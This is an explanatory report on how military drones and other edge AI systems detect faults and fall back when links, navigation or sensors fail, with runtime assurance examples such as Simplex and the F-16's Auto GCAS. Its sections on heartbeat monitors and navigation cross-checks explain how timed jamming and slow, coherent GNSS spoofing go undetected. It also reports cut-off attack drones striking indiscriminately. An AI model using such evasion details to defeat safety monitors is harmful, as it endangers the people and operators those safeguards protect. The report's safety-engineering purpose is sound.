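# Graceful Degradation and Fail-Safe Fallback in Military Edge AI

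## What does it mean for military AI to fail safely?

Militaries now run AI on drones, boats, vehicles and field computers that work close to an enemy who tries to cut them off from their operators. Designers therefore plan a fallback, which is what the machine will do if its radio link drops, its satellite navigation fails or its camera loses a clear view. Engineers have long built fallbacks into aircraft, cars and lifts, which can usually do something harmless when they are in trouble. In combat there is often no harmless option, and this is the main reason it is hard to make military AI fail safely.

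Edge AI runs on the device or in the unit that uses it, not in a distant data centre. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the work is divided. Developers train models in data centres because training takes huge amounts of data and computing power. They then compress a small, specialised model until it fits on a processor that a drone can carry. The drone applies the model to video from its own camera, a step known as inference, so no video has to leave the aircraft. However, the onboard model is narrow, and when the input is unlike its training data, there may be no larger model or person within reach.

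Links, navigation and sensors tend to fail together because so much of the chain runs on radio. In the ordinary case that CSIS describes, a drone fixes its position by GPS and streams video to a command post dozens of miles away, where computers pick out threats and pass targeting data to the artillery. Jamming drowns out a signal by transmitting noise on the frequencies the receiver is tuned to. Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. In Ukraine, both sides jam communications, and Russian forces have jammed GPS across whole areas. Radar also relies on radio. Smoke, fog or darkness can defeat a camera but jamming can't, though an operator who sees only through that camera still loses the view if the video link drops.

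In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts that were supposed to cover for each other. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), an advisory handbook for people who buy and design uncrewed vehicles, tells designers to minimise such failures. They are easy to build in by accident. For example, a drone designed to fly home by GPS when it loses its radio link also loses that fallback if one enemy unit jams both.

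Military texts call these conditions DDIL, usually short for "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited". In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to assume that they will have poor or no connectivity in most future operations, and lists jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons as causes. Defence and AI companies helped fund the study, but its publisher, the Atlantic Council, kept control of the conclusions. If Daniels is right, machines will operate in fallback mode for much of their service life, not only in emergencies.

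### Fail-safe, fail-operational and graceful degradation

In a fail-safe design, the failure itself pushes the machine into a condition meant to do little harm. For example, electric current holds a lift's brake open, and if the current fails, springs clamp the brake shut. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) uses a definition from the US civil aviation regulator, which requires that any malfunction affecting safety make the system "revert to a state that is known to be within acceptable risk parameters".

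The best-known military case is nuclear. The US Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes how the service planned to launch its alert bombers on a warning that might prove false. Crews would fly to a given point on the route and turn for home unless they received a "go" word, so a bomber whose radio failed would return rather than attack. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes the same logic under the name "Positive Control", in which alert bombers stayed in their orbits unless a coded order sent them on towards Soviet territory.

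The memorandum also reported that the "go" word had reached 95% of the aircraft in tests. At that rate, about one bomber in twenty would have turned back in a real war. The Air Force accepted this loss, which it expected better radios to reduce, because the opposite error was starting a nuclear war by mistake. The memorandum noted that nobody could turn a missile back, so missiles had no equivalent fallback.

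A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure. A car with electronic steering and two steering motors can still steer when one motor fails. The 2021 Department of Defense guide gives a nearly identical military example, a driverless convoy truck whose steering has duplicate position sensors and duplicate controls. Duplication adds weight, power use and cost, and a small drone has tight limits on all three.

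Graceful degradation lies between the two. The 2007 Department of Defense guide uses NASA's wording, "a planned stepwise reduction" of function while the essential functions continue. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes the mechanism in software, where the computer stops its less important programs so that the more important ones keep running. Drivers know it as limp-home mode, which lets a car with a faulty engine drive slowly to a garage. The 2021 guide describes a military counterpart, in which a ground robot lost its command signal, switched to driving itself, and backed out to a preset point at reduced speed, using a rear sensor to avoid obstacles.

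People use all three terms loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that research on automated driving, and most car safety standards, used them without defining them. Under its own definitions, a system is fail-safe only with respect to a specified fault in a specified situation. Pulling over is a sound response to many faults on a quiet road, but where there is nowhere to pull over, stopping may leave the passengers in danger, even though the industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition". Stopping can also be dangerous in war, where an enemy is looking for stopped vehicles.

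### The main fallbacks

Six behaviours account for most of what designers choose from, often in combination:

- Defer: hold the action until the link, better data or a human decision is available. A drone circles, or a command post leaves a decision open.
- Return or stop: go back to base, go to a preset point, land, or switch off the engine.
- Hand over to a simpler controller: a small, predictable program takes the controls from the complex AI and keeps the vehicle within safe limits.
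- Hand over to people: an operator takes the decision, or a staff goes back to maps and voice radio. When people take a whole task back from AI, the term is manual reversion.
- Hold fire: keep moving and sensing, but do not use the weapon.
- Continue on earlier orders: finish the task as last instructed.

A lift stuck between floors harms nobody because nobody gains from its being stuck, but an enemy can take advantage of a disabled boat. The 2021 Department of Defense guide describes an uncrewed boat that detected its steering cable had snapped and went into its preset safe state, spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative. Either would do on an empty test range, but near an enemy, a spinning or drifting boat is easy to ram, shoot or tow away. It is also an obstacle to friendly vessels. During a US Navy test in 2025, one drone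 boat stalled and another ran into it.

The same guide lists the vehicle's cost, its sensitive information and its possible reuse by a captor as reasons to design for safe recovery. The 2007 guide already listed features to stop an enemy from capturing and reusing a vehicle. Preventing capture can conflict with protecting bystanders. Crashing in an empty zone, which the 2021 guide offers as one response to a lost link, may spare people on the ground but leave a wreck for the enemy to study. Flying home keeps the vehicle out of enemy hands but may bring an armed weapon in an uncertain condition back to a base full of people.

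Whether a weapon that can no longer tell friend from enemy should hold fire depends on its job. Holding fire is often the safe choice for an attack drone, since the result is usually just a missed target. If an air defence battery holds fire, incoming aircraft and missiles can hit both the battery and whatever it was protecting. But firing on bad information can destroy friendly aircraft, as US Patriot batteries did over Iraq in 2003.

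Handovers have different limits. The 2021 guide describes an aviation standard, ASTM F3269-17, in which a safety monitor checks a complex function and can switch to simple, predictable recovery controls. Such a backup can hold a drone level and keep it off a hillside, but it cannot tell a tank from a tractor, so it cannot take over targeting. Handing a decision to a person works only if the person is reachable, has time, and can see enough to do better than the machine.

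Continuing on earlier orders is attractive to commanders because the mission can go on despite jamming, but those orders can become outdated. The 2007 Department of Defense guide warned that a weapon without direct human control might strike a target that was no longer hostile, where a human would have noticed the change and held back. As a partial remedy, the 2021 edition proposes that a human approval to attack should expire after a time that suits the mission. This limits how old an approval can be, but it doesn't help if the target's crew surrenders before the approval expires.

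### What counts as a safe state

A fallback aims to bring the system to a safe state, a term that the Department of Defense's 2021 guide defines in two incompatible ways. The body of the guide defines it as a state that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment, so an armed weapon is unsafe in storage but safe while attacking a target, "except to the enemy". The glossary defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities, a standard that no armed drone on an attack run could meet.

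Only the version based on acceptable risk is much use to a weapons designer, and it leaves open whose risk counts and who accepts it. The guide lists what the response should depend on when a link or critical part fails: current rules of engagement, the vehicle's location, its operating environment, who or what is in control, and how badly battle damage or low power has reduced its performance. Several of these change during a single flight. A drone that fails may need to land if it is over its own lines, fly on if it is over a town, and do something else over enemy trenches.

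The 2007 guide had a weaker requirement, that an uncrewed system move to a "pre-determined and expected" state after losing its command link. Predictability matters a lot to the soldiers nearby, but a system in an entirely predictable state can still kill the wrong people.

### One drone, three losses

A small armed drone, invented for illustration but close to real ones, has a camera and a classifier, a neural network that sorts images into categories such as truck, tank or person. It also has a satellite navigation receiver and a radio link that carries video to the operator and orders back. Its autopilot also uses a compass, a barometer for height, and motion sensors. The operator sends it to a road ten kilometres away, and it may attack only a target that the operator has approved. Real drones in Ukraine divide the work similarly. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026)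 reports that pilots still fly them by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the drones on the last stretch to the target, called terminal guidance.

If a drone loses its radio link but everything else works, it can still determine its position and fly home, circle and wait, or go on to a target that the operator has already approved. However, the operator can no longer approve a new target or cancel an earlier approval. Under the 2021 Department of Defense guide, a machine that has lost communications should not select and attack targets that no human chose beforehand. Ukrainian units already use drones that continue their missions without the link. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reports, citing an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, that aircraft with some autonomy can complete a combat task after Russian jamming has cut them off.

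If satellite navigation fails but the radio works, the operator can still watch the video and steer by roads and rivers. Without an operator, the drone can hold its height and heading, but a compass shows only which way the nose points, not where the aircraft is. If the autopilot fails to correct for a crosswind of five metres per second, the drone will drift three kilometres sideways in ten minutes. Reports on Russia's Geran long-range attack drones describe two aids for navigating without satellites. *Ukraine finds Russia's Geran drones fitted with a compass* (Katola, 2026) describes magnetometers, which GPS jamming cannot affect. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes stored pictures of the terrain that help the drone find its way. Only the pictures can correct the drift, and they are no use in thick fog.

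A drone that loses its camera can still fly home by satellite navigation, or go wherever the operator directs it, but neither the classifier nor the operator can identify anything. More often, the camera still works but the classifier has low confidence in its output. For that case, the 2021 guide recommends setting confidence boundaries, so that the system rejects any output outside them and passes the decision to a human. This is a good fallback, but it requires a working radio link.

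Jamming is likely to cut a drone's link to its operator and its satellite navigation together. The operator then can't check an uncertain image, and the drone can only estimate its way home, with an error that grows by the minute. If an approved target is already in view and the approval has not expired, the drone can finish the attack. Otherwise it can circle until its battery dies and fall on whatever is below, land where the enemy might capture it in working order, or attack a target that its classifier has picked without a human.

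The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) gives the Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov's account of an attack on 2 December 2026. One Ukrainian system was blocking GPS over the capital and another was breaking the drones' radio link to their pilots. Beskrestnov said that when a Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia builds as the Geran, loses remote guidance, it normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out. That day, he said, the Russians had used a different program, and the drones were striking "anywhere" under their own guidance. The attack, by 29 jet-powered drones, killed nine people, injured 47, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Beskrestnov advises one side in the war and was writing on the day of the attack, and the pattern of damage alone cannot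 show whether the hits were random or deliberate. He acknowledged, however, that electronic warfare can neither bring a Shahed down nor send it to a chosen area.

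## How does a system know it is no longer fit to act?

A fallback starts only when a monitor triggers it. Monitors compare the radio link, the sensors or the AI's output with a limit that a designer chose in advance. A monitor can raise a false alarm, which sends a healthy drone home or leaves it circling over the enemy, or it can miss a real fault and leave a faulty drone on its mission. Moving the limit usually makes one error rarer and the other more common. Armed forces rarely publish their settings, so the clearest public accounts come from open-source autopilots for small drones and from research on cars and civil aircraft.

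### Link heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is still connected. MAVLink is a message format for drones. Its *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* gives one heartbeat a second, with a timeout after four or five misses, as typical for radio links.

Designers keep timeouts short to limit how long a drone flies without control. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for an open-source autopilot, warns that a drone under manual control keeps following the last known position of the pilot's stick until the timeout expires. At 20 metres per second, a five-second timeout means 100 metres of uncontrolled flight.

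However, a short timeout also causes false alarms, because radio links lose some messages even when nobody is jamming them. Suppose that each heartbeat has a probability p of getting lost, independently of the others, and that the monitor triggers after k misses in a row. The average number of heartbeats until it triggers is:

T = (1/pᵏ − 1) / (1 − p)

Let T(k) be the average number of heartbeats until k in a row have been missed. The link must first reach k − 1 misses in a row, which takes T(k − 1) heartbeats on average, and then one more heartbeat is due. With probability p it is lost and the monitor triggers. Otherwise the count goes back to zero and the wait begins again. So T(k) = T(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × T(k), which simplifies to T(k) = (T(k − 1) + 1) / p. Starting from T(0) = 0 and working upwards gives the formula.

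At one heartbeat a second, the results are:

| Random loss | Misses in a row needed | Average time until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 65 minutes |
| 50% | 5 | 62 seconds |
| 50% | 10 | 34 minutes |
| 20% | 10 | 141 days |

Requiring ten misses makes false alarms far rarer, but it doubles the detection delay to ten seconds.

Real jamming comes in bursts, so the losses are not independent and the formula can be badly wrong. If a jammer blocks the link for 12 seconds in every minute, the average loss is still 20%, but a five-miss monitor triggers every minute instead of every 65 minutes. A ten-miss monitor also triggers every minute. A jammer that transmits for four seconds out of every five could destroy 80% of the traffic without ever triggering a five-miss monitor, because every fifth heartbeat gets through. A designer therefore needs to know how long the bursts last as well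 as how much traffic they destroy.

A late message can also look like a lost connection. In *Incoming MAVLink data handling*, a thread on the PX4 forum, a developer traced dropped connections in a prototype to a heartbeat that arrived a fraction of a second late.

A heartbeat proves only that some program is sending heartbeats and that short messages are getting through. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, the documentation for a library that connects software to drones, says that the library normally keeps sending heartbeats even when the application around it has frozen. An optional timer, off by default, stops the heartbeats unless the application keeps resetting it. On the forum of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, a user named Corrado described a drone whose onboard computer was generating heartbeats locally. The autopilot kept receiving them whether or not the ground station was in contact,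 so it never entered its fallback.

Links can also fail in only one direction. According to the documentation of NGCP, an uncrewed-vehicle project, when a vehicle stops receiving heartbeats, only the vehicle can tell that the link is broken. The project's ground station therefore reports back how much of the vehicle's data is arriving, with "unstable" as a middle state between connected and disconnected. Slow links need their own monitor. In the tests with commercial DJI drones in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025), the worst normal delay between command and response was about two seconds, and the paper's detector treats any longer delay as a fault.

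### Disagreement between navigation sensors

A jammed satellite receiver usually stops reporting a position, which is easy to detect. Spoofing is harder to detect, because the attacker transmits imitation satellite signals and the receiver reports a wrong position as though it were working normally.

Autopilots check for spoofing by comparing sensors. Between satellite readings, a program called a Kalman filter uses the motion sensors to predict the drone's position, then compares each new reading with the prediction. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* gives the example of a GPS position that suddenly jumps while the accelerometers show no sudden acceleration. The software scores its uncertainty about compass, position and velocity from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm when any two scores stay above a threshold for one second. According to the manual, which suggests thresholds between 0.6 and 1.0, a low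 threshold may make the drone land during a sharp manoeuvre, while a high one lets it fly further off course before the alarm.

Because motion sensors drift, a designer has to decide how long to trust the position they predict over the satellite position. ArduPilot rejects a satellite position that is too far from the prediction, but if the disagreement lasts, usually for about seven seconds, it resets its estimate to the satellite position. The reset corrects the estimate when the motion sensors are at fault, but it also lets a spoofer take over the estimate by sending false signals for long enough. PX4 offers two modes. The default assumes that satellite navigation is generally reliable, and it can reset to a false position if it has no other position source. The alternative is for flights where satellite navigation may be lost permanently, and it rejects readings that differ greatly from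 the estimate. Neither mode can detect false signals at start-up, when there is no earlier position to compare them with.

A second source of position helps only if it fails independently of the first. PX4 can compare two satellite receivers and raise an alarm if their positions differ by more than five metres for two seconds. This catches a broken receiver, but a spoofer's signal can reach both antennas and shift both positions together. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) recommends cross-checks with motion sensors or cameras, which do not depend on satellites, though the cameras need visible features on the ground.

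Slow spoofing is the hardest kind to detect, because each false reading is close to the filter's prediction. The US Air Force Academy ECE course text *Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI* explains that the filter blends a corrupted measurement into its estimate like any other and raises no flag. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated an attack that slowly shifted the reported positions of a whole swarm in the same direction. The distances between the drones did not change, so checking a drone's position against its neighbours did not reveal the attack. The autopilot's built-in alarm did not trigger either.

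Park and Yoo also tried a monitor that examined the sequence of small disagreements over time. It detected the attack in all 20 runs at every speed of drift they tested, and raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. Ten runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. An alarm doesn't give the drones their true position, so they still need another way to navigate.

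### Image quality

An image-quality check looks for the effects of fog, darkness, glare or mud on the lens. It measures simple properties of each picture before the AI processes it, and rejects pictures whose measurements fall outside set limits.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on the input to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The check measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of visible edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejected any image with a value at the extremes of the training set. The researchers tested it on 2,212 synthetic images with artificial fog, blur and noise.

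The check was too strict in some conditions and too lax in others. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of the images. The check caught nearly all of those errors, but it rejected 95% of all images, including most of those the network got right. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and the check missed about 85% of the errors. Fog changes an image's overall appearance a lot, but this network coped with it fairly well, whereas the blur affected the network's accuracy more than it affected the four measurements.

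Where the limit is set matters because accuracy can drop suddenly. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested camouflaged-object detectors on images with five levels of damage, and two got much worse between blur levels three and four. A quality check can also encounter new conditions. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) describes a small network that screens out blurred images, but notes that all its results are for motion blur, so poor focus and low light remain untested.

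### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can fail even on a sharp, well-lit image if the image shows something absent from the training data, such as a new type of vehicle or a truck under an unusual camouflage net. Out-of-distribution detectors measure how far an input is from the training data. This distance is only a rough guide to error, because networks often classify unfamiliar images correctly and sometimes misclassify ordinary ones.

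For their main experiment, Dario and colleagues used ordinary images without artificial damage and put two more monitors alongside the image check. One rejected images when the aircraft's position or angle was outside the range of a normal landing. The other compared values inside the network with those that had accompanied correct detections in training. The results, converted to 1,000 images, were:

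| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Position and angle | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image appearance | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Values inside the network | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, and about three in four of their rejections were false alarms. Dario and colleagues concluded that these rates are not good enough for safety-critical use.

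The monitor of internal values had the fewest false alarms on ordinary images but did badly on damaged ones. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and this monitor missed 94% of the errors, while the image check caught all of them. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network it supervises, so whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. In a real aircraft, the position monitor would need navigation data, which an enemy may be jamming.

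Flight data is easier to monitor than images because much of it has known limits. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* combined fixed rules, such as a range for the throttle, with five algorithms that learned normal patterns and voted on each reading. In simulated flights with strong wind, faulty sensors, a weak motor or a crash, the system detected an average of 94% of abnormal readings and raised false alarms on 2.3% of normal ones. Each part caught readings that the other missed. The rules caught every reading from a barometer stuck at zero, while the learned patterns caught under 3% of them. With the weak motor, the rules caught 28% of the abnormal readings, the learned patterns caught 64%, and the two together caught only 68%.

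The system took about 1.3 seconds per reading on a small onboard computer, so with a false alarm rate of 2.3%, a healthy drone would get a false alarm about once a minute. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* reports that most false alarms were isolated, and suggests waiting for several abnormal readings in a row. By the heartbeat formula, requiring three in a row would increase the average time until a false alarm to about 29 hours if readings were independent. Detecting the weak motor would take about nine seconds instead of two.

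### Model confidence

Most classifiers output a confidence score with each answer, so the simplest way to monitor one is to set a minimum score, like the boundaries in the Department of Defense's 2021 guide. But a classifier with a degraded sensor can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

This follows from the way many classifiers calculate confidence. The network gives each category a score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a clear picture gets scores of 6 for truck, 3 for tank and 1 for car. Softmax turns these into about 95%, 5% and under 1%. If fog lowers every score by five points, the evidence for all three categories is much weaker, but the percentages stay the same because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. If the fog also hides the features that separate a truck from a tank, the tank's score may end up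 three points above the truck's, and the classifier will report a tank at about 95%. Unless the designers add a category for "none of these", the percentages are divided only among the categories the network was trained to recognize.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) measured the effect in two models that answer questions about pictures and are small enough for edge devices. The test used 100 photographs of food, damaged in six ways, with four possible answers each. In severe artificial darkness, one model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while its average stated confidence stayed near 87%.

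The probability that this model assigned internally to the words of its answer was a much better signal under mild and moderate damage. In most of these conditions, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 90% of the time. In severe darkness that fell to 62%, where chance is 50%. The other model also failed in the dark. Food photographs are very different from drone video, and the darkness was synthetic, but the pattern is a problem for a fallback that relies on confidence, because the signal failed where the model most needed supervision. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs instead of relying on a confidence threshold afterwards.

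Studies of object detectors, which mark where things are in a picture, found a milder effect. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and how often it is right. For Faster R-CNN, the gap grew from 20 percentage points in clear weather to 28 in rain. Lighter detectors, which suit small drones better, were more consistent. In *COD10K-C*, one model's calibration error rose only from 2.4 to 3.9 percentage points on damaged images.

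Missed objects are a bigger problem for confidence thresholds, because a detector that overlooks a truck produces no confidence figure to compare with the limit. On the operator's screen, a missed truck looks the same as an empty road. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers trained a detector on one set of road images and ran it on another, and most of its errors were misses. It adds that a threshold chosen on ordinary images cannot guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that raw confidence was the best warning sign of those it calculated from a detector's output, though detections may disappear or become unstable under strong degradation. Confidence is worth monitoring, but only alongside a check that works when the detector reports no objects.

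### Age of stored data

A system that is cut off has to work from stored maps, target lists and orders. An age monitor checks the time stamp on each item against a limit. PX4, for instance, stops using a satellite receiver that has sent nothing for two seconds. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide similarly proposes an expiry time for human approvals to attack.

The right age limit for stored data depends on how fast the thing it describes can change. A truck moving at 15 metres per second can be anywhere within 1.8 kilometres after two minutes, while a bridge stays in place for decades. Setting a limit for buildings is harder because their use can change while their coordinates stay the same. A time stamp shows when someone recorded or updated an item, which may be long after anyone last checked the information. A unit without a link can calculate how old its copy is, but it cannot find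 out whether anything has changed.

An age warning also depends on the people who receive it. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. *CNN: Το φονικό «λάθος» στη Μινάμπ* (Σγούρδου, 2026) relays a CNN report that US military personnel had ignored warnings about old information in a database, and puts the number of schoolgirls killed at 168. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress were calling for the results of the military investigation. If CNN's account is right, better detection of old data would not have been enough, because people went ahead despite the warnings.

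### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a fallback

If a single threshold both starts and ends a fallback, the system can switch back and forth between modes, because conditions near a limit rarely stay on one side of it. A home thermostat avoids this by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis.

In the heartbeat example, a five-miss monitor triggers about once a minute at 50% random loss. If the next heartbeat to arrive ended the fallback, the drone would return to normal mode about two seconds later and keep switching back and forth for the whole flight. If the drone instead had to receive ten heartbeats in a row, the same formula would give the average time it stays in the fallback, with the probability that a heartbeat arrives in place of p. That time is 42 seconds at 20% loss. At 50% loss it is 34 minutes,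 which is reasonable for a link that bad.

The PX4 autopilot applies the principle to satellite navigation. It drops a receiver after two seconds without data, but signals must pass its quality checks for ten seconds before it uses them to navigate. After a satellite failure, the mission resumes if the fault clears while the drone is still holding position, but once a return or landing has begun, PX4 continues it even if the fault clears. Continuing prevents flicker completely, but it also means that a short burst of jamming can end a mission.

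Waiting alone is a poor way to check a signal that has just returned. In *EKF3*, a thread on the ArduPilot forum, a user described a drone that flew steadily by camera while GPS was unavailable. When GPS returned, its position was wrong by about 300 metres. The filter appeared to accept it anyway, and the drone lost stability. The post does not suggest an attack, but jamming a drone and then spoofing it would produce the same sequence. A good spoofer can send a clean, steady signal for ten seconds or ten minutes, so the drone also needs to compare the returning position with a source the spoofer does not control, such as the camera.

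## How does control pass from AI to a simpler backup?

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor watches a controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, and replaces it with a simpler, dependable backup when the vehicle gets too close to a limit. The switch must happen while there is still time to recover. Designers use the method mainly for flying and driving, where a computer can calculate what "too close" means.

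Air forces are interested in runtime assurance because neural networks are hard to certify in the usual way. Inspectors of aviation software expect to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out that a neural network's code gives them nothing to trace. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe neural network controllers as "difficult or impossible to certify" under the US military's airworthiness criteria. Runtime assurance lets engineers verify the monitor and the backup instead. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, they don't have to repeat that work when the main controller changes, a big advantage with AI that developers retrain often. The same tutorial warns that the method adds to confidence in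 the main controller but cannot replace it.

### The Simplex architecture

Most of these designs resemble Simplex, an architecture from Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two programs that sort lists, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not to change, add or delete any. A checker then tests in one pass whether the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

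Checking a steering command is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to check something easier, which is whether the backup could still recover the vehicle after it obeyed the command. A poor command is acceptable if the answer is yes. Simplex therefore needs four things:

- An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, which does the job well most of the time.
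- A trusted backup, which does less but is simple enough to verify.
- A recoverable set, meaning all the combinations of position, speed and so on from which the backup can still keep the vehicle safe.
- A monitor, which checks whether the next command would take the vehicle out of that set.

Many times a second, the untrusted controller proposes a command and the monitor predicts the resulting state. If that state is in the recoverable set, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

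Sha uses the Boeing 777 airliner as a real-world example. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary software uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary software can handle.

Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the backup, the backup must run on time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the designers planned for. The first is difficult on a small drone if the AI and the autopilot share a processor, since a program that freezes the processor stops both.

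### When the backup has to take over

A vehicle can be within its safety limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has broken no rule yet, but no brake can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable set, which is some way inside the limit.

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second straight towards a boundary it must not cross, and the backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 / 8 = 50 metres. If it takes half a second for the monitor to react and the brakes to take effect, the drone covers another 10 metres first. The backup must therefore take over at least 60 metres from the boundary. In general:

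distance = v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. With the same delay and brakes, the results are:

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Braking distance | Minimum distance for takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 112.5 m | 127.5 m |
| 40 m/s | 20 m | 200 m | 220 m |

Each row is one point on the edge of the recoverable set. A fixed distance would be a poor substitute because 60 metres is far too much at 10 metres per second and far too little at 40.

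The 60-metre figure also depends on the drone knowing its position exactly. If its position estimate could be wrong by 10 metres, the backup must take over at 70 metres. If the monitor checks only ten times a second, the drone may travel two more metres between checks.

Damage is a more serious problem, because it can change how well the backup works. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may no longer suit the vehicle after a physical failure. If a damaged propeller halves the drone's braking to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs 110 metres to stop. A monitor that still uses 60 metres would let it cross the boundary at about 14 metres per second.

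An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup has to turn away. The radius of a level turn is v² / (g × tan φ), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 40 metres per second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, the radius is about 163 metres, and the aircraft needs additional room to roll into the turn. When the motion is too complicated for a formula, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state. If the simulated vehicle stays within its limits and ends in a stable condition, the real one can still be recovered.

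### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The best operational record for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. Its untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over. It recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance the jet had been falling in little more than three seconds.

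The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because it includes a later case. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of about 640 F-16s, so the number of pilots saved has already passed the forecast. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious.

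*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If so, the system would prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

Auto GCAS can also act on a false alarm, which engineers call a nuisance activation. Fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose, and a needless pull-up could spoil an attack and make pilots distrust the system. The design rule, according to Air Combat Command, which runs most US fighter units, is that Auto GCAS should activate only when it has to, so it takes over very late. In the system's first save, which Air & Space Forces Magazine describes, it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive "at the very last possible second". Public figures for nuisance activations are much harder to find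 than counts of saves, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the designers balanced preventing crashes against avoiding needless pull-ups.

### Safety limits around an AI pilot

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In late 2022, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA let AI fly it. They relied on "safety trips", a mechanism from the 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

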